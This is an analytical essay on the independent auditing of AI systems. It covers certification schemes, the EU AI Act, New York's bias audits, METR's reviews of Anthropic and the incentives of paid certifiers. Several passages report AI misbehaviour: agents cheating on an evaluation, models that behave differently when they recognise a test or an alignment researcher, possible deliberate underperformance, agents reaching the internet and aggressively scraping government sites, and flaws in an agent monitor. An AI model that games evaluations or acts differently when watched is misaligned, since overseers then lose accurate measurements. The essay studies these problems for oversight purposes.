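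In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs the examination with AIUC-1. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they called it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA has also opened a consultation on revising the SOC 2 criteria.

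Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, welcomes the pairing. But in Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, she warns that an evaluator may agree to a narrow scope and issue a favorable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She adds that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls it reviews. Her firm sells these services and gains from stricter rules about who may provide them, but she is right on both points. The second seems to apply to AIUC's help with closing gaps. She also criticizes the White House accord of September 29, in which AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, because it doesn't define who qualifies. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with checks of very different quality.

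### Conformity assessment in the European Union

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system (roughly, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. This is a procedure for showing that the system meets the law's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For some systems, the provider needs a notified body, an organization that a member state has designated to do assessments. Many notified bodies are private certifiers.

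Most of the uses that the EU AI Act lists as high-risk do not need a certificate from an outside body. Article 43 lets providers of software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers assess that software themselves.

| Kind of AI | Who assesses it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
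| Listed biometric uses, such as identifying people by their faces at a distance | The provider, if it fully applies the EU's official technical standards; otherwise an outside body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as lifts and many medical devices | Usually a notified body, as part of the product's normal assessment | August 2, 2028 |
| General-purpose models, including frontier models | No conformity assessment; developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, and the European Commission can check | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

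The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus, largely because the technical standards were late. A provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. Certificates from notified bodies last at most four years for the listed uses and five for AI in regulated products.

High-risk systems will carry the CE mark, which also appears on products such as toasters. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears next to the mark. If there is no number, a buyer can assume that the provider checked its own work. The provider also makes the first judgement about whether a system on the list is high-risk. It can decide that the system isn't, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must document its reasons.

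### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires outside audits of some AI tools. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

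The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool picks 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The audit shows how selection rates compared in the data the auditor used. It doesn't show that the tool picks good employees, and it doesn't cover age or disability.

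Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The researchers could not tell whether the other 95% were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement or outweighs the other factors in a decision. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that it needs no audit, and it does not have to tell anyone. The researchers called a missing report "null compliance" because it might mean that the employer had violated the law, used a tool outside the law's scope or used no tool at all. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair,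 but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of enforcement found that the city had done little to resolve the doubt. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the law's first two years. Three quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had found one case of noncompliance among 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

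The department has since agreed with most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include looking for violations instead of waiting for complaints. That should catch employers who use a covered tool and publish nothing. Searching their websites won't be enough, though, because whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight recruiters give its scores, and the employer holds most of the evidence for that.

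## Can outsiders judge a frontier AI system?

An auditor checking a hiring tool in New York at least knows what to calculate. An evaluator judging whether a frontier model is safe to release has to decide what to measure, and the developer controls the model and may replace it within weeks. In 2026 outside evaluators got more access to the leading companies than before and found serious faults. But they could rarely say that a system had no others, and a safety certificate would have to state something close to that.

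### What a product test takes for granted

Engineers have learned how toasters fail from a century of burns and kitchen fires, and the toaster standard tests for those failures. A second laboratory that repeats the test on another toaster from the same factory should get the same result.

Nobody has a comparable list of failures for frontier models. Few test plans written before last summer would have included 1,200 agents working together to cheat on an evaluation, as OpenAI's agents did. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control.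 Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but a model may score well because its training taught it to game those benchmarks.

The product is also harder to define. A frontier model runs together with instructions, filters and monitoring software, and the developer can change any of them. Cybersecurity evaluators normally switch off the filters that customers get, to learn what the model could do if somebody got past them. The models in Anthropic's July incidents were running without those filters, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Tests with and without filters measure different things, and a buyer might care about either.

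Repeating a test is also less informative. A model's output is partly random, so an evaluator has to run the same task many times. An evaluator that sees no failures in 1,000 runs can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. If customers make a million such requests a day, the model could still fail up to 3,000 times daily. This upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n for n runs without a failure, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million such runs.

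That arithmetic also holds only if the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, and there is growing evidence against this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes as peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2, the model Anthropic released in November, a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because it came from a couple of days' work on a single task.

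Anthropic's own figures support this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card (the developer's published test report) for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5, an earlier model. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Readers therefore know that the other results need some correction but can't tell how large it should be.

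### What each kind of access can establish

When a model does badly on a test of hacking skill, an evaluator may want to know whether the model could have done better. How well the evaluator can answer that depends mainly on what the developer lets them see.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model inputs and reads the outputs, as a customer does. This can prove that a model is able to do something, since one success is enough, but it gives much weaker evidence that a model can't. A model might score low because it lacks the skill, refused the task, got a poor prompt or underperformed on purpose. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments still use only public information and publicly available products.

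Grey-box access also shows the evaluator part of what happens between input and output, such as the reasoning the model writes before it answers or the probabilities it gave to other possible words. The evaluator can tell that a model is failing a test on purpose if its reasoning contains a plan to do so. Finding no such plan is weaker evidence that the model is trying to pass, because models leave some of the things that affect their answers out of their written reasoning.

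White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity as it runs. The evaluator can look for internal signs that the model has recognized a test, which is how Anthropic arrived at the 43% figure. It can also train the model a little further on hacking tasks. If the score jumps after very little training, the skill was probably there already. But even with this access, researchers can interpret only part of what goes on inside a large model. Developers also have good reason to worry about copies of the weights, which are the most valuable thing they own.

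An evaluator with access to a company's documents, staff and training data can find out whether the training data included the test questions, whether an earlier version of the model scored much higher, or whether a manager cut testing short to meet a deadline. Experiments on the model alone wouldn't reliably uncover these facts. But a well-written safety plan doesn't show that the model behaves as planned, and the company usually decides which documents to hand over.

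An evaluator would probably need all of these to certify a frontier model. Developers currently grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues note that this arrangement gives developers substantial influence over when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish.

### Four levels of assurance

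Since access varies so much, two audits of the same model can deserve very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish them. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Transluce, UL Solutions and AIUC. Some of their employers would carry out the audits, so the group has a stake in the proposal, but they are fairly blunt about what auditors can't do.

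The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to take the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor does | What it assumes about the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | That the company's account is broadly honest and complete | The peak of practice in January 2026; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
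| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and assesses risks across the company | Less, because the auditor can check more statements for itself | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Less again, though it can't fully exclude deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rules out deception serious enough to change the conclusion | Nothing important that the auditor hasn't verified | Not yet feasible |

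AAL-2 would be a large improvement. An auditor at that level could catch a careless test or a flattering summary and examine models that the company uses internally and never sells. A company determined to deceive the auditor might still succeed.

Brundage and colleagues call the top two levels not yet technically or organizationally feasible. AAL-4, for example, would require the auditor to know that the model it tested is the one customers are using, that nobody removed anything from the logs, and that the company isn't training another model on undisclosed computers. A financial auditor can confirm a balance with the bank, but an AI auditor has no comparable third party to ask about an undisclosed training run. It would need to check the company's computers directly and more or less continuously, without creating a new way for spies or competitors to steal from the company.

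As a partial solution, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarize material that is too sensitive to share. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for research and trials that would make the higher levels practical and affordable. Until that work succeeds, every certificate for a frontier model will depend to some extent on the developer's honesty, which many relying parties doubt.

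### METR's two assessments of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the best available example of what a capable outsider can do. In October it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. In November it published its own investigation of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, for which it had far more access.

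The October review covered a 186-page risk report that Anthropic published in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that, after the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the danger that a model would tamper with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made some small changes after hearing from the company but kept their conclusions.

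In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

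If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, that is an awkward basis for a certificate. The finding gets weaker with each more capable model, even if nothing else at the company gets worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges some of the same gaps, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and might recognize tests more often.

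For the November assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they conducted about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as calling the access unprecedented. The access covered data on training methods and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

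METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The main public evidence is AECI, an index Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025, AECI scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

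The uncertainty is wider than that interval implies. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It could not rule out that the earlier period was unusually slow, that causes other than AI explained more of the change, or that automation was closer than it appeared and the true acceleration was higher. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes further progress harder to measure, and the link between benchmark scores and real-world usefulness is uncertain.

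An outside reader can do little to narrow this down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions freely, and they included a table describing what they had seen but could not discuss, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. They also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

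Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is the industry's strongest argument for secrecy, and it is partly about safety. If evidence that AI is speeding up research would also help competitors speed up theirs, publishing it could make the problem worse. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details should stay confidential. But the same rule would let a company hide embarrassing evidence, and a reader who sees only the redacted version can't tell whether it has. METR could tell because it had seen the material, so its right to disclose any redactions, and whether its findings depended on them, was valuable.

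Anthropic also limited the work by dropping a check METR had planned of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had no power to insist on the check, whereas a bank that stopped its auditor from examining its loan book would be expected to explain why.

### When the model recognizes the evaluator

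In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, which raises a different problem. The experiment tested whether models behave differently depending on who seems to be using them. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 describes the study in detail in *面对对齐研究者，Claude会心虚* (2026).

The researchers created 280 user identities in four groups of 70. The first group contained well-known people in AI, including 23 specialists in safety and alignment. The second had ordinary names but the same employers as the first. The third contained celebrities from outside AI, and the fourth, the baseline, contained invented profiles of ordinary Americans.

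Claude then did four tasks for each user identity. It predicted what it would do in an ethical dilemma and how confident it was in that prediction, estimated its chance of solving a difficult exam question, graded conversations from 1 to 10, and answered requests that might have been innocent or harmful. The right answer did not depend on the user's identity in any of the tasks.

The differences were small on average. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident about its own behavior and 1.5 points less confident about solving the exam question. Its grades were 0.11 points lower. Differences of that size would rarely turn a pass into a fail.

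Claude's behavior differed most for the people most likely to be running a safety test. The researchers ranked all 280 identities by how far Claude's behavior departed from the baseline across five measures. Safety and alignment specialists made up 8% of the list but took the top five places and eight of the top ten. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, ranked first, with an average departure of 4.31 standard deviations. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and wrote its October review with two others, ranked fourth, with 3.23.

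When the user appeared to be Askell, Claude's confidence in its own behavior fell by about five points. On the ambiguous requests, it was 7.3 points less likely to express suspicion and 8.1 points more likely to give substantial help. When the user appeared to be Emily Bender, a linguist and well-known critic of the AI industry, Claude was 14 points more likely than the baseline to express suspicion and 13 points less likely to give substantial help. Refusal rates hardly changed, so an evaluator who counted only refusals would have missed most of these differences.

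Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't have helped much either. Of 14,066 reasoning records, only 0.84% mentioned the user's identity. When the researchers switched the reasoning off, 80% to 83% of the shift in confidence for well-known AI figures remained.

A smaller version of the experiment covered 24 models from six families and used Askell as the main test case. Of the 24, 22 were less confident when she seemed to be asking than when ordinary users were. The difference was statistically significant for 16 models, and no model was significantly more confident. Newer models were often less likely to mention the user's identity in their reasoning records. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 30% of its records, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

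None of this shows that a model was trying to fool its evaluators. Models may have learned from their training data that alignment researchers expect modest claims. But a certifier needs an accurate measurement, whatever the model's motive. If an evaluator reports that a model expressed suspicion about 40% of risky requests, part of that figure may reflect how the model treats evaluators in particular. The evaluator can repeat the test under many identities, as Transluce did, but that multiplies the number of tests and addresses only the clues the evaluator has thought of.

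### Time, staff and computing power

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic amounted to about half a year of one person's work. In that time, METR had to understand a company with its own unpublished methods, decide which data to request, interview staff, analyze the results and negotiate the redactions. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff for the job, among other failings. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Six people are still very few to assess a leading AI company, and every other developer that wanted the same scrutiny would need six more from a small pool of specialists.

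The records alone are more than people can read. After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, and the first pass flagged 9.2 million for a closer look. Anthropic had Claude read these, which would have taken one person more than 75 years of full-time work at one minute each.

An outside evaluator would have to do something similar. This takes a lot of computing power, and the best tool may be a model made by the company being evaluated. METR used most of its free allowance from Anthropic for data analysis. It also acknowledges that AI companies have provided access and computing credits for its evaluations more generally. Evaluators without such help have to choose their tests carefully. peralice measured the effect of only one change to the prompt because measuring more was too expensive. The three million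 clean runs in the earlier example would be infeasible if each run were a software task that takes an agent several hours.

An audit can also go out of date when a developer changes its model or releases a new one. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". Anthropic's August report assessed the risk from its models as of July 15. METR's review of the misalignment section appeared fourteen weeks after that date, on October 20, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. The November assessment came out on November 5, and Fable 5.2 followed four days later.

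Bad results also go out of date. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities in it as it stood on or before July 21. OpenAI later said it had fixed those that affected the system in actual use. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had not verified this, so readers have only OpenAI's word for the fixes.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold, and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. For example, a finding about a model's safeguards would lapse if the developer replaced the filters. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with automatic monitoring of things that change quickly, and would return after a major release or a serious incident. METR has moved in a similar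 direction, judging in its June progress report (METR, 2026) that regularly assessing a whole company was much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model on the day of its public release. Regular company-wide assessments would also cover the models that companies use internally for months before outsiders can test them.

### What outsiders have found anyway

One good example can prove that a system has a fault, so outsiders can be useful long before they can certify anything. The weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring are one case. Transluce has found others without any special access, by looking for traces that AI agents left on the public internet. In September it reported that agents appeared to have used aggressive techniques to get data from American and Canadian government websites. This method does not always identify the source, and in several investigations Transluce could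 not determine which model was involved or which company was behind it.

Preparing for an outside check sometimes leads a company to find problems itself. The search behind Anthropic's July disclosure missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic might not have found it if nobody had asked for the files. The episode also shows that an honest company can hand over an incomplete record by accident.

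Outsiders have also caught companies claiming more than their evidence supported. In February, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. After seeing additional non-public material, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) later published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it described.

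The August report led to a more serious disagreement. Anthropic's safety policy treats "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" as an early warning that AI may be starting to improve itself. In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up progress significantly, but by less than that doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

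METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not concede that its public statement in August was wrong. It is unclear whether METR's review influenced the decision. The August statement was literally consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but only someone who had read the private report could have known how close that estimate was to the threshold.

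## Does payment by the certified firm corrupt the verdict?

A certifier paid by the firms it judges has an obvious motive to pass them. The usual reply is that it has a stronger motive to judge accurately, because firms buy a certificate only if relying parties believe it, and selling false ones destroys that trust. In some markets payment has badly distorted verdicts, while in others paid certifiers have done well for decades. Much of the difference seems to come from how many clients a certifier has and how likely anyone is to catch a false pass. *Intermediaries Revisited*, a law article on certification markets, notes that legal theorists usually assert that reputation makes certifiers with repeat business nearly infallible, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

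### How much a reputation is worth

A simplified example shows why the number of clients and the chance of exposure matter. Suppose a certifier has n clients that all pay the same fee, and one with an unsafe product threatens to leave unless it passes. If the certifier refuses, it loses 1/n of its income. If it gives in, it keeps the client, but there is a probability p that somebody exposes the false pass and the certifier loses its whole business. Giving in therefore costs it a share p of its income on average, so refusing makes financial sense only if p is greater than 1/n.

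A certifier with 1,000 clients should refuse if the chance of exposure is above 0.1%. A certifier with six clients, which is about the number of companies developing frontier models, should refuse only if it is above 17%. If three certifiers each had two of those companies as clients, the chance would have to be above 50%.

The example assumes that exposure puts a certifier out of business, which is often too optimistic. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports that Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage-backed securities. They are still the two major rating agencies. If exposure costs a certifier only a share s of its business, honesty pays only if p × s is greater than 1/n, so the required chance of exposure is higher.

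| Business lost on exposure | 1,000 clients | 6 clients | 2 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.1% | 17% | 50% |
| Half | 0.2% | 33% | Honesty never pays |
| A tenth | 1% | Honesty never pays | Honesty never pays |

This leaves out that the certifier might replace the lost client, fear a lawsuit, or refuse to lie. On the other hand, its other clients might also leave once they hear that it fails companies. Nobody has measured the chance of exposure for a frontier AI certificate, but 17% seems hard to reach, because an outsider would often need access that the developer controls to show that a model should have failed.

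### What the formal models add

Strausz (2004) develops a more careful version of this argument in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*. His model favors honesty by assuming that buyers learn a product's true quality when they use it, so they discover every false certificate and never trust that certifier again. The certifier may still cheat, because it gets the bribe now and loses the fees only later.

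Future fees must therefore be large enough to outweigh a bribe, so honest certification can't be cheap. It may even require a higher price than a monopolist would choose to maximize profit. When certificates cost more, more producers of decent goods go without one. Buyers then think better of uncertified goods and pay more for them, so the maker of a bad product gains less from a false certificate and offers a smaller bribe. Suppose the best possible product is worth 1, testing is free and the certifier gets the full value of any bribe. Strausz's formulas then give a profit-maximizing price of 0.25 for the monopolist, while honesty is easiest to sustain at about 0.29. Even at that price, the certifier will stay honest only if it values the next period's income at no less than about 85% of this period's.

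Strausz also found that honesty is easiest to sustain when one certifier has the whole market. A certifier with many clients risks all its future fees whenever it sells a verdict, but it can collect only one bribe at a time. If rivals split the market, each has fewer future fees to lose.

A monopoly has a different drawback. In Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), a monopoly certifier does best, under certain conditions, by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still take a large share of the gains from trade. Roughly, sellers pay because buyers would think the worst of them without a certificate, and a certificate with very little information is enough to prevent that. The verdict could be honest and still tell a relying party almost nothing. Lizzeri also showed that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal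 everything. Competition may therefore draw out more information, but it also makes honesty harder to sustain.

Real certifiers tend to disclose little. *Coarse Grades* points out that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories publish a pass or fail and usually keep the exact results confidential. America's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected cost. According to *Opacity and honest certification* (2013), a certificate that reveals nothing gives producers no reason to bribe anyone. But it also gives them no reason to improve their products, which matters for AI because developers choose how much to spend on safety.

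A certifier also has a reputation among the firms that might hire it. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, modeled a monopoly certifier whose accuracy attracts sellers of good products but sometimes repels sellers of bad ones, who would also have paid a fee. The certifier's profit is highest at a middling level of accuracy, so a certifier that cares about its reputation may choose to become less accurate.

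Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, asked whether reputation was enough to discipline the rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. In their model, reputation works only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and when its reputation is good enough it inflates ratings every time, so the most trusted agency is the most tempted to inflate. In support, Mathis and colleagues found that the three main agencies had given their top grade to a growing proportion of securities backed by risky home loans over the previous eight years, other things being equal. Honest overconfidence about house prices might also have produced a similar trend.

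If the model is right, a large laboratory that earns most of its money from certifying toasters and cables would be a safer AI certifier than a specialist with no other income, though the specialist might well be more competent. This assumes that a scandal over AI would also make the laboratory lose its toaster business.

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, modeled how the value of a credit rating agency's reputation changes with fees, default rates and competition for analysts. They concluded that agencies are more likely to issue inaccurate ratings in a boom than in a recession. A certifier of frontier AI would start out in a very large boom, with its clients competing for its staff.

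### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. In the part of the scheme that economists studied, each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

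Hardly anyone believed the reports. Plants and auditors said that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator made little use of reports it considered inaccurate, and industry went to court to have the audits abolished because the regulator wasn't following up on them.

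Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
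- They had staff of engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The misreporting was especially blatant for airborne particles. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. The auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59%.

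Under the reform, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Some false reporting continued, as auditors in the reformed group reported 39% of plants as just under the particle limit, while the colleges found only 14% in that range.

The experiment can't show that the plants' money was the problem, because the researchers had too few plants to test each change separately and introduced them all as a package. The plants no longer paid the auditors directly, but the auditors also got nearly twice the usual fee and faced a real chance that somebody would recheck their work. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. A plant could secretly top up an auditor's flat fee if nobody rechecked the readings, and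 rechecks alone would do little if plants could still choose auditors known for leniency.

The accuracy bonus started a year after the other reforms, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. When it began, the pollution auditors reported at reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, interrupting a steady decline. This suggests that the bonus made reports more truthful, but it is weaker evidence than the main result, because every auditor in the reformed group became eligible at once and something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that rechecking helps, since auditors under the old system reported more accurately after the colleges had recently rechecked one of their other plants.

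Some audit firms in the study worked for both groups of plants in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the reformed plants. The difference between the groups therefore wasn't simply due to better auditors joining the reform. The same firms reported truthfully more often when the arrangement gave them an incentive to do so.

### When clients can go elsewhere

Gujarat's plants could choose their auditors, and drivers in New York State can choose which licensed private garage tests their car's emissions. The state fixes the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price. But tests also bring in repair customers, and repairs can be worth over $2,000 a year for a single car. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

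*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. A facility's pass rate was about 0.07 percentage points higher for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles. Only about 7% of cars failed, so this amounts to passing roughly one in every 100 cars that should fail. The first competitor had about three times that effect.

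The study was observational, so pass rates might have been higher in areas with more competing garages because the cars there were different. Three comparisons make that explanation less likely. Facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of competitors nearby. Competition had almost no effect on pass rates for cars from 2001 or later, whose tests were harder to manipulate. It also had no clear effect for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

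Competition explains only part of the leniency. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York estimating that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail get a fraudulent pass. Official supervision had not stopped these passes. In 2010 New York audited every facility at least once, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109.

Competition may also have lowered the quality of credit ratings when Fitch became a serious rival to S&P and Moody's. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew, the two older agencies' ratings went up, matched the market's view of risk less closely, and became worse at predicting default. The timing fits this explanation, but Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising for other reasons, so this is weaker evidence than the garage study.

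Shopping around for a certifier can distort results even if every certifier is honest. Suppose each of three honest certifiers has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe AI system by mistake, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that hires all three and publishes only the best result has about a 27% chance of getting a pass for an unsafe system. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for AI auditors partly to prevent this. Those terms would have to cover audits that a developer commissions but doesn't publish.

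### Who pays for a bond rating

In the early 1970s, the rating agencies changed who paid them, which gives a more direct test of whether payment matters. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

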